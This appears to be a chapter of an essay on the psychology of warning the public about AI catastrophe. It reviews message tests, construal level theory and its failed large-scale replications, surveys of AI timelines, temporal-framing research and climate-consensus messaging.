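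### Why messages about extinction came last

None of these experiments was about AI catastrophe. The closest thing to one is the message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025, well before the hacks and warnings of the following summer.

Researchers wrote 18 short messages about the dangers of AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, but not in every demographic group. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, for example, it came fourth.

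Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction messages did badly because the danger is abstract and unconnected to people's own lives, whereas almost everyone has a job or knows a child. This is close to an argument from psychological distance, and these results are compatible with it, but others from the same test don't fit well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality and mental health, though most people have far more experience of money trouble and anxiety. One of the most personal messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme.

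Plausibility may explain the ranking better. If Carl thinks an AI takeover is science fiction, he will pick almost anything else as more compelling. The theory defines events that seem improbable as distant, so a defender could count his disbelief as distance, but disbelief and remoteness call for different remedies. A story set on Carl's street next year might persuade someone who believes in the danger but thinks of it as remote, while Carl would still see it as science fiction.

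Familiarity may matter too, because a message people have already heard is easier to agree with than a new one. Only a couple of months earlier, the press had covered the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, and people in the researchers' focus groups kept bringing up those cases. Job losses had been in the news all year.

The respondents were also judging what they would act on, which depends partly on whether they think acting would help. Ruth can easily imagine a petition leading to age limits on chatbots. She may find extinction much more frightening and still doubt that her signature would prevent it.

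The test can't separate these explanations. The researchers didn't ask how distant or how likely each danger seemed, and they didn't record whether anyone signed anything. Because respondents had to choose between messages, the test shows only which ones they preferred, not how many people each one moved. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

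The researchers wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public behind rules on AI, including rules to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their test is better at showing which messages work than why they work, which isn't surprising, since campaigners can often manage without knowing why. The researchers also acknowledge that they inferred their psychological explanations from research on other topics and had no direct evidence that these apply to AI.

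A proper test would give people messages about AI catastrophe that differ only in how close they make it feel, then measure how close and how likely it seemed and whether people acted afterwards. Going by the climate experiments, the effect on action would probably be small. It might be larger if AI resembles satellite security, a subject on which few people had fixed views. That resemblance was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now, after a year of heavy news coverage in which liberals became much more worried about AI and conservatives did not.

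Trippenbach and colleagues recommend working around the problem. They would campaign on jobs and children, which people already care about, and use the resulting pressure to win measures such as safety testing before release, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. This wouldn't make AI catastrophe feel any closer. They admit that the campaign might stall at something like age limits on chatbots, which would satisfy the public but do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

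## Whether distant things are thought about more abstractly

Trippenbach and colleagues partly blamed abstractness for the poor performance of their messages about extinction, as Weber had for the weak response to warming. Weber traced the abstractness to distance, the link that is the core of Trope and Liberman's construal level theory. The theory did badly when psychologists recently tested it on a very large scale.

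### What the theory predicts

Suppose researchers warn that the AI agents running a big cloud company's data centres could escape their operators' control, and that nobody would be able to shut them down. In one version of the warning this could happen next month, and in the other in thirty years.

If Ruth reads that it could happen next month, the theory predicts she will think about details, such as whether the plumbing firm's payroll runs on that company's servers and who will be on shift when things go wrong. If she reads that it could happen in thirty years, the theory predicts she will think about it in general terms, such as "people losing control of their machines".

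Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* why people might think about distant things more abstractly. The gist of something stays useful in times and places where its details would not. For example, a request to "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere, but "play a CD" only where people have CDs. Similarly, Ruth can't know who will run data centres in thirty years, so she has little reason to picture them.

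So far this is common sense, since Ruth can't think about details she doesn't have. But the theory also predicts that distance makes people think abstractly about things they know well. This is why many of the experiments are about chores like locking a door, which people will probably do the same way next year as they do now.

Abstract thinking is then supposed to make people give more weight to why something is worth doing and less to how they would do it. Suppose a pollster asks Ruth whether the company should take its agents offline. If the danger is thirty years away, she will mostly consider whether people ought to stay in charge of machines. If it is a month away, she will also wonder who would do the agents' work, what it would cost, and whether she could still pay the plumbers on Friday.

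Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Todorov, Goren and Trope that found a pattern like this. Participants said how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns, some very likely to happen and others very unlikely. When campaigns were less likely, people were more willing to sign up for those with attractive content and less willing to sign up for those that were easy to take part in.

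So the theory doesn't predict that a distant warning will leave people indifferent. Ruth may be more willing to support a shutdown thirty years away because the practical objections bother her less. Brügger (2020), in *Understanding the psychological distance of climate change*, criticizes researchers for using the theory in ways that don't fit its original form, and thinks other theories sometimes suit the subject better.

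### The early evidence

In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations. Psychologists call this measure d, and usually consider 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

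Fujita and colleagues extended the idea to physical distance in 2006. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine doing 13 household tasks in a new apartment, either just outside New York or just outside Los Angeles. Students who imagined Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions of the tasks (d = 0.55).

These are large effects from very small samples. The margin of error on the 1998 result ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the result was compatible with anything from a trivial effect to a very large one.

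Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of whether distance makes people think more abstractly and found an average effect of 0.475. In another 179 studies, which measured the supposed consequences for people's judgments, predictions and behaviour, the average was 0.526. Researchers with no connection to Trope and Liberman got effects about as large as those who had worked with them. The team calculated that it would take more than 15,000 missing studies with no effect to make the first result statistically insignificant.

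Soderberg and colleagues also found signs that studies with small effects were missing from the literature. A standard correction reduced the averages to 0.299 and 0.383. They preferred the uncorrected figures because they expected that unreliable questionnaires, which tend to make effects look smaller than they are, would roughly offset the inflation from the missing studies.

That estimate was probably too high. In 2024, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with newer methods and estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. The literature also contained far more positive results than experiments of that size should produce, even if the theory were true. The figure of 15,000 missing studies is weak support for the effect if the published studies exaggerate it.

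### Seventy-eight laboratories

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, ran four experiments like these with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Reviewers examined the plan before anyone collected data. The team repeated the 1998 and 2006 experiments as closely as they could. They found no suitable experiments to repeat for social distance and likelihood, so they adapted the same method for those. Each person took part in one experiment and read either the close version or the distant one.

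| Kind of distance | Close version | Distant version | Original effect | Effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A home just outside one's own city | A home just outside a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | Somebody similar | Somebody very different | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend who will probably move house | A friend who probably won't | – | 0.03 |

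A positive number means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts. Only time had a positive effect distinguishable from zero, and only barely, with a margin of error from 0.003 to 0.16. People who imagined next year chose, on average, about a third of an abstract description more, out of 19, than people who imagined tomorrow. Each experiment had nearly 3,000 people, enough to almost certainly detect an effect of 0.2.

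The social result, in which distance seems to make people think more concretely, probably comes from a flaw in the questionnaire. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might be asked to imagine either Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or Paul, who is 44 and doesn't, and then to choose descriptions of what that person is doing. The abstract descriptions tend to be more flattering. Greeting someone can be "saying hello" or "showing friendliness", and resisting temptation can be "saying 'no'" or "showing moral courage". People who like the sound of Hannah will naturally credit her with friendliness and courage, regardless of how abstractly they are thinking.

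A reviewer had spotted the problem in advance, so Calderon and colleagues had asked about 600 other people to rate how positive the descriptions were. They rated the abstract ones as more positive by about 0.7 standard deviations. After the team accounted for this, the social effect disappeared (d = 0.006), while the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12. This also casts doubt on older research, because the questionnaire is the field's most widely used measure of abstraction.

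*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at an earlier conference in 2025, reported similar results. Researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with two and a half times as many participants as the originals, 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below .10, or a d of roughly 0.2 at most. Because the studies were chosen at random, the failures can't all come from an unlucky choice of experiments.

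These results also cast doubt on the theory's explanation of how distance affects judgment. If distance barely changes how abstractly people think, abstract thinking can't explain the large effects of distance on judgments in the older experiments. Either distance changes judgments in some other way, or those effects were exaggerated too.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal. They argue that many participants weren't paying attention, that some weren't native speakers of the language they were reading, and that some translations lost the original meaning. They also argue that the distance manipulations were confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant things sounded, and that the team didn't properly check whether they worked. The defenders reanalysed some of the data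 and ran a new replication, and found an effect of time in both.

These concerns can be partly addressed with the data. Seventeen percent of participants, a large share, couldn't correctly say what they had been asked to imagine, but the effect of time was still 0.08 when they were excluded. Second translators checked the translations by translating them back into the original language, and the team found no sign that results varied by country or language.

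The complaint about the checks is stronger. To find out whether the manipulations worked, Calderon and colleagues asked people how close or distant something like "tomorrow" felt, but each person rated the wording of an experiment they hadn't taken part in. Nearly everyone will agree that next year is further off than tomorrow, so the ratings don't show that people had next year in mind while choosing between descriptions of locking a door. But every item in the questionnaire repeated the date, so it would have been hard to forget entirely.

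The best evidence for the defence may come from *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, in which Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood took more trouble to make people think about the date. Students picked the right date from a calendar, either a day or a year ahead, and then spent a full minute imagining their lives at that time. The team excluded anyone who got the date wrong. Among the remaining 485 students, those who had imagined a year ahead chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for the others (d = 0.276). The test was fairly strict, since the team had published its analysis plan beforehand, and it was run partly by a supporter of the theory, Ledgerwood, who had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis.

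That effect is more than three times the one Calderon and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. The margin of error starts at about 0.10 in the smaller study and ends at 0.16 in the larger one, so a true effect between those values would fit both. It would still be a small fraction of the original effect. Perhaps people do think a little more abstractly about the distant future when they dwell on it. Soderberg and colleagues suspected something similar in 2015, because experiments in which people imagined a distant time or place tended to find larger effects than those that mentioned it in passing. But Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished experiment with 897 people in which the distant future made people think slightly more concretely.

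### What would settle the dispute

Both sides could design an experiment together and agree beforehand on which results would count against the theory. It would need native speakers, a questionnaire in which the abstract answers aren't more flattering than the concrete ones, and preferably another measure of abstraction. Finding another measure is hard. When Calderon and colleagues tried five on a computer, only the one with the flattering answers worked.

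An experiment could test the defenders' best explanation of the failure by having half of the participants read a date in passing and the other half spend a minute imagining it. It would need about 5,000 people to detect an effect the size of the one the 78 laboratories found, compared with about 400 for the one Sánchez and colleagues found.

The hardest part may be agreeing on what counts as a failed replication. Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, tried to replicate a related finding, that a journey seems shorter if it takes place far away. He asked students in the Dutch city of Tilburg to guess the price of a short taxi ride, either in Tilburg or in Groningen, 270 kilometres away. The ride in Groningen should have seemed shorter and so cheaper. In two experiments, the students instead guessed slightly higher prices for it, but the differences were small enough to be chance.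 Trautmann argues that the theory is too loosely specified for a result like this to refute it, since its supporters can always point to some difference in the design.

A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, recommends revising the theory as evidence comes in instead of declaring it a success or a failure. This is reasonable as long as the revised theory predicts when the effect will appear, because a theory that applies only to the experiments that worked would not help someone write a warning about AI.

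### Fear and scepticism

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered*, had already used the theory to argue against the standard advice to communicators. In their reading, making climate change feel closer should change what people base their decisions on, but should not by itself make them more willing to act.

Two experiments led some people to think of climate change as distant and others to think of it as close. When judging the risk and deciding whether to support action, people in the first group relied more on their scepticism, while those in the second relied more on their fear.

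This could explain why proximising has so little effect on average. Ruth is frightened of climate change and has few doubts about it, so she supports a carbon tax whether the danger seems close or distant. Carl doubts the science and isn't frightened. His doubts keep him opposed to the tax when the danger seems distant, and though they matter less when it seems close, he has no fear to make him support the tax. Making the danger seem closer should mainly win over people who are both frightened and doubtful, and it could reduce support among people who are neither. These changes would partly cancel out.

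The evidence for this is incomplete. Brügger and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they relied on people's own reports of how afraid they were, but not when they manipulated fear themselves. People who say they are afraid of climate change probably also know more about it and care more about the environment, and these or other differences could have produced the pattern. Or the attempt to frighten people may have been too weak.

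### What is left for AI

None of these experiments involved AI, and almost none had people thinking thirty years ahead. Most of the experiments on time that Soderberg and colleagues collected compared dates no more than a year apart, and only a handful compared dates close to ten years apart. They found that larger gaps produced larger effects, so the gap between next month and thirty years from now might matter more than the gap between tomorrow and next year. But that trend comes from the same published studies that have since replicated badly.

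The result for likelihood may matter more, since many people regard AI catastrophe as improbable. Participants who read that a friend had a 5 percent chance of getting a job, and so of moving house, thought about the move no more abstractly than those who read that the chance was 95 percent. So doubt probably doesn't work by making people think abstractly, though it could still be harmful in other ways.

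It is therefore hard to argue that people dismiss AI catastrophe because its distance makes it abstract. The warnings may be abstract simply because people write them that way. "Loss of control" doesn't specify who loses control of what, and the phrase would be just as vague if the event were a month away.

Communicators can make a distant risk concrete without changing its date. When Calderon and colleagues were choosing their questionnaire, they found that directly asking people to imagine things more abstractly or more concretely had a very large effect on their answers (d = 1.42), many times larger than any effect of distance. A warning about 2056 could describe engineers discovering that their shutdown command no longer works, and plumbers not getting paid that Friday. Readers would probably picture it quite concretely, despite the date.

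Whether they would then act on it may depend on the reader. If the idea about fear and scepticism is right, a warning set thirty years ahead will persuade mainly people who already find it believable. Detail may also make a warning less convincing, as the complaints about the satellite stories suggest, because naming the company, the command and the unpaid plumbers gives Carl more to disbelieve.

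## Whether short forecasts make AI catastrophe feel near

Many people who warn about AI expect it to match or overtake human experts within a few years, so their job would seem easier than that of climate campaigners. If dangers always felt as near as their predicted dates, much of the public would already feel close to AI catastrophe, and distance in time would explain very little of the public's inaction.

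### Dates and feelings

Ruth, the bookkeeper, will retire in 2041. That feels close because she pays into her pension every month and has already chosen the town she will move to. She has also read that AI could surpass human experts by 2030. That is eleven years sooner but feels much further away, because none of her plans depend on it and she only half believes it.

A timeline predicts when AI will have a certain ability, but readers have to judge for themselves whether that ability is dangerous. Someone might accept that AI will match the best accountants by 2030 and look forward to the savings. A short forecast can make catastrophe feel near only to people who have heard it, believe it and think that AI of that kind would be dangerous.

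Stories can also make an issue feel much closer without any change in forecast date, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found for satellite attacks and science cuts. Most of the change came at the lower end of the scale, so the stories mainly reduced the number of people who felt the issue had very little to do with their own lives.

### What the public expects

Americans already expected powerful AI soon in 2018. *High-level machine intelligence*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from that year. Their median estimate was a 54 percent chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person by 2028. When the researchers combined the answers using the method of an earlier survey of AI experts, the public gave even odds by 2026, and the experts by 2061.

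In late 2026, machines still can't do most plumbing. But even in 2018, the respondents' short timelines didn't alarm them much. Only 12 percent expected the technology to be extremely bad for humanity, and slightly more supported developing it than opposed it (31 to 27 percent).

Five years later, people gave even closer dates. In the 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median American expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, within two years and sentient AI within five.

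In autumn 2025, 49 percent of 2,000 American adults surveyed thought that companies would develop "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five, according to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that respondents first read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This probably led some people to predict superhuman AI sooner, although few said they expected so quick a transition.

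In a 2024 Swedish survey, by contrast, 66 percent of respondents thought AI would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 72 percent thought it would never do every job as well as humans (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025, *When Will AI Transform Society?*). Fewer than one in ten expected uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years.

Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, but the questions also differed. The Swedish researchers first asked whether each thing would happen, yes or no, and then asked when. Someone who gave uncontrollable superintelligence a 40 percent chance would reasonably answer no and be counted as expecting it never to happen. The American pollsters asked only about timing and offered "never" as one of several answers. Wording affects experts too. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds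 by 2047 when asked about machines outperforming people at all tasks, but by 2116 when asked about automating all occupations, although the two outcomes sound much the same.

Many people also don't seem to hold firm expectations about AI. In a poll reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24 percent must have thought both were likely. These views can be reconciled, but most people who held both probably hadn't tried to reconcile them.

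### What forecasters expect

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming AGI arrives, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

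These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it would move the experts' median date to the late 2050s. The experts also gave a 25 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20 percent overall. Someone deciding how much to worry should probably pay more attention to that chance of early arrival than to the median.

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all head AI companies, have forecast superhuman AI in the near term, sooner than the median expert expects. Americans who expect expert-level AI within two years are therefore closer to the company heads than to the median expert, though the dates aren't strictly comparable because the definitions differ.

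On a more specific question, the public expected slower progress than the experts did. The panel forecast when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. So the public does not consistently expect powerful AI sooner than specialists do. Many people expect it very soon when asked in general terms, but give later dates when asked about a particular ability.

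### Experiments that change the date

Surveys can't show whether hearing a shorter date would make people worry more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, but for job losses to AI rather than catastrophe. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers, including software engineers, teachers and nurses, by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A fourth group read no date.

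According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with nearer dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss. They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When the researchers combined the three groups that read forecasts, reading one did raise concern about unemployment, but it didn't change people's views on policy.

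UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss. Surprisingly, the worry was about losing a job within the next decade, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Menon and Zhang suspect that 2060 sounded more credible. For example, a teacher who read in March 2024 that AI might replace her by 2026 could see no sign of it at her school.

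This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a single significant result among three dates could be chance. If they are right, a short date makes an event nearer in time but less believable. That would be a problem for anyone warning about AI, because the forecasts that should feel most urgent would also be the easiest to dismiss. It would also reverse the usual pattern, in which people are less certain about more distant events.

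The experiment wasn't about catastrophe. As with satellite security, people may have fewer fixed views about catastrophe than about their own jobs, so a near date might matter more, or it might sound even less believable.

Researchers in health and other fields have longer studied messages that stress near consequences. A message about smoking, for example, can stress bad breath next week or lung cancer in thirty years. The meta-analysis *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception* (2022) combined 97 estimates from 6,808 people and found that messages about near consequences were slightly more persuasive, with an average correlation of .07. The correlation was .10 for perceived risk, so someone who read the near message would see more risk than someone who read the distant one about 56 percent of the time. It was .07 for intentions, and there was no effect on attitudes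 or behaviour.

A smaller meta-analysis of health messages, described by CHRC, a health-communication centre at the University of Maryland, found much the same. Messages about the present strengthened people's intentions more than messages about the future, but had no significant effect on attitudes or behaviour.

By these standards, it is unsurprising that Menon and Zhang did not change people's views on policy, but a little more informative that shorter dates did not raise worry. If their four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect the usual effect on perceived risk more than nine times out of ten. So short AI forecasts may work less well than "soon" messages about health, perhaps because a smoker can check his own breath, while nobody can check a forecast about AI until the date arrives.

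Some messages that a threat is near may work better than average. Messages that named specific dates had larger effects, and AI warnings often name a year. Fear may also help, and warnings about AI catastrophe are already frightening. In a climate experiment reported in *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024), frightening messages about the short term made people recognise the problem more and feel more involved than hopeful ones did.

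### What a shorter date does to the risk

A shorter forecast can give people a good reason to care more, whether or not it makes catastrophe feel near. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe in the next 10 years, with the same risk *p* each year. The chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − *p*)^10, which must equal 0.9, so *p* is about 1.05 percent. If the same 10 percent is spread over 75 years, *p* is about 0.14 percent.

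Ruth thinks about next year's taxes, the five years left on her car loan and the fifteen years until she retires, but she doesn't plan 75 years ahead.

| How far ahead Ruth plans | Risk in that time if 10% is spread over 10 years | Risk in that time if 10% is spread over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05% | 0.14% |
| 5 years | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| 15 years | 10% | 2.1% |
| 75 years | 10% | 10% |

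Over the life of her car loan, the shorter forecast gives her about seven times as much risk. Somebody who cares equally about the next 75 years would see no difference in the total. (Whether Ruth ought to care less about the later years is a separate question about discounting.)

The date matters even to people who do plan that far ahead, because it affects how much risk they take by waiting. If Congress spends five years arguing about a law that would remove the danger, people will have already faced about half of the total risk in the 10-year case before the law takes effect, compared with about 7 percent in the 75-year case.

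The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over time, since most accounts of AI catastrophe require AI more capable than today's. Suppose Ruth accepts the median expert's 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and thinks AGI would have a one in ten chance of quickly leading to catastrophe. Her estimate of the risk by 2039 is then 2 percent, or about 0.16 percent a year, which is close to the 75-year case. If she believes the company heads instead, her estimate could be several times higher. How much reason she has for concern therefore depends on whose dates she trusts, even if her view of how dangerous AGI would be stays the same.

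It isn't clear that anyone would feel the difference between 1.05 and 0.14 percent a year, since both sound like "probably not". People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than 1 percent a year, but it is much harder to say what Ruth should buy or do about AI.

### The example of climate change

A critic could accept all this and say that nearness doesn't matter much. Van Valkengoed and colleagues found that most people already thought climate change was happening here and now, yet the response was weak. If people don't act on a danger that has already arrived, they seem unlikely to act on one forecast for 2030.

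People can see climate change as present and still be complacent, which is a good objection to anyone who thinks nearness is enough. There are two reasons to think AI might differ, though neither is very strong. First, people see the warming so far as present, but they may still regard the worst of it as remote. AI catastrophe, if it comes, may come all at once, so a person who really believed it was five years away would be thinking of the whole disaster, with no mild early version to get used to. Second, a deadline can organise work in a way that a gradual change can't. Companies spent years repairing their computers before January 1, 2000, because older programs stored years as two digits and could have failed that day. But nobody disputed that date and each company knew which computers to fix, whereas forecasts of AI catastrophe provide neither an agreed date nor a clear list of what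 to fix.

A University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people found that participants were more concerned about present harms from AI, such as job loss, bias and disinformation, than about future threats to humanity, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Nearness could explain some of the difference, but present harms are also more certain, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

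The hacks of 2026 may have done more than any forecast to make loss of control feel present. Ortutay and Sanders describe the risk of AI evading human control as once "the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported dates that year only slightly earlier than before. This fits the idea that people respond more to what has happened than to predicted dates. But the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown at about the same time as the hacks, so the polls can't show which mattered.

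### When the date passes

When short forecasts are wrong, people also find out sooner. If someone warns of catastrophe by 2030 and it doesn't happen, people may take the next warning less seriously, even if it turns out to be right.

When a forecast date passes without AGI, how much less seriously people should take the forecasters depends on the probability they gave. Suppose Carl thinks there is an even chance that a group of forecasters is reliable. If it is, the chance of AGI by 2030 is whatever the group says. If it isn't, Carl puts the chance at 5 percent. Then 2030 passes without AGI. If the group said 90 percent, Carl should now think there is only about a 10 percent chance that it is reliable. If it said 50 percent, he should think there is about a 34 percent chance. In both cases he is right to trust the group less, and it would be unfair to call that complacency. But news reports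 and social media tend to give the year without the percentage, so Carl may never learn that the group said 50 percent.

Forecasters also revise their dates, which can look like backtracking. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that during 2025 three AI Futures researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their dates for AGI later. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but someone who reads a headline about each revision might conclude that nobody knows anything.

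The experiments above didn't test how concern changes after a forecast date passes without the predicted event. Menon and Zhang surveyed people only once, so their results don't show how the group that read "2026" feels now that the year is ending and schools still employ teachers.

The public may not see AI forecasts as a string of false alarms, because forecasts have also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR, which measures this, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

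People probably remember a missed date for catastrophe better than a benchmark reached early, and they can believe that AI is improving quickly while doubting that it will kill anyone. Forecasters could limit the damage from a missed date by saying in advance what they would expect to see along the way, such as AI agents that resist shutdown in tests. Readers could then check the warning against events before its final date.

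## Doubt about whether it will happen, and the lack of expert consensus

Some people doubt that an AI catastrophe will ever happen, and better forecasts of when it would happen won't change their minds. Trope and Liberman's theory treats this doubt as hypothetical distance, the likelihood dimension of psychological distance. But people can mean several things when they call a danger hypothetical, and most of them have little to do with distance.

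### Unreal, unlikely or unknown

Carl, who owns the plumbing firm, calls an AI takeover hypothetical. He might mean that it feels unreal, because he can only picture scenes from films. He might mean that he has thought about it and considers it very unlikely. Or he might mean that nobody knows how likely it is.

An event can feel unreal, be unlikely, or have unknown odds without the other two being true. Carl knows he will die, but on most days his death feels unreal to him. He thinks a fire at his house is very unlikely, but it feels real because he once watched a neighbour's house burn down. He can easily picture a new pipe sealant leaking, but nobody knows how many joints will fail after twenty years.

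Psychological distance is about how things feel, so it covers the sense that a catastrophe is unreal, but not the belief that it is unlikely or the belief that nobody knows how likely it is. If Carl says the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand, he is making a claim about AI, and anyone who disagrees needs to give him evidence. If he says nobody knows the chance, he is making a claim about the state of research. A vivid story might make the catastrophe feel more real to him, and might even persuade him to raise his estimate, but it wouldn't answer either claim or give him a reason for the change.

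Trope and Liberman counted unlikely events as distant because people seemed to think about them more abstractly. In 2020, Calderon and colleagues failed to replicate this finding and advised against treating likelihood as a psychological distance until more was known. But their 2026 experiments found almost no effect of time or space either, so the same test would largely rule those out too. A stronger reason to keep probability separate is that different things would change Carl's mind about it than about the other distances.

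Few people say that AI catastrophe is unreal when pollsters ask for their reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Only about 3 percent of the answers dismissed the risk as science fiction, and two people said that AI couldn't cause harm because it isn't physical. The most common objection was that other problems matter more. But the statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which invited people to object to the comparison. Someone who feels that AI catastrophe is unreal might also find it more natural to say that nuclear war is worse.

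### Telling people that climate scientists agree

Carl can't check a climate model himself, so he could reasonably go by what climate scientists think. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues based their gateway belief model on this idea. They proposed that when people learn how strongly scientists agree, they become surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. In the model, perceived agreement is the "gateway" because it leads to these changes, which then increase support for public action.

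To test this, the team told people that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. A control group read unrelated news. Both groups answered the same questions before and after.

Kahan reanalysed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). People who read the message estimated scientific agreement almost 13 percentage points higher than the control group did. But the groups were about equally sure that climate change was happening, equally worried, and equally supportive of action. Twenty-seven percent of people who read the message expressed the highest possible level of support, compared with 29 percent of the control group, who read about Star Wars. According to Kahan, the original analysis obscured this because it measured the message's effect only on perceived agreement and used correlations for every later step.

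In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that the message influenced people's beliefs directly and, through those beliefs, their support for action. They also reported a large replication.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) offers some support to both sides. Among 10,527 people, a message about the consensus had a substantial effect on perceived agreement among scientists (d = 0.47), but much smaller effects on belief that humans cause climate change (0.10), belief that it is happening (0.06) and worry (0.05). It had little or no effect on support for public action (0.02). Someone who has read the message will give a higher estimate of agreement than someone who hasn't about 63 percent of the time, but will be more worried only about 51 percent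 of the time.

So the steps of the model may all be real, but the effect is very small by the last step. If the message works entirely by changing perceived agreement, raising perceived agreement by one standard deviation would raise worry by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

People in the 27 countries may have had little to learn from the message, since they already estimated scientific agreement at about 85 percent on average. The message made those who started with lower estimates more certain that climate change was happening. But there was weak evidence against the same pattern for worry and support for action, so high starting estimates can't be the whole explanation.

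Other experiments have found that consensus messages change people's estimates of expert agreement more than their other attitudes. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) found that a consensus message in a news article raised readers' estimates of agreement but none of their other climate attitudes. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that telling people how strongly doctors and scientists support vaccines changed their estimates of agreement but not their attitudes or their willingness to be vaccinated, although surveys show that both correlate closely with perceived agreement. Kahan also cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message made people surer that humans cause climate change, but the effect was gone six months later.

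Even the large effect on perceived agreement is open to question, because people who have just read "97 percent" may simply repeat it when asked for a percentage. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that participants who answered exactly 97 also changed their own beliefs slightly more than the others did, which is some evidence that they weren't only repeating the number.

### What happens when scientists seem to disagree

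The model also implies that people who see scientists disagreeing should worry less, and this is the half that matters for AI.

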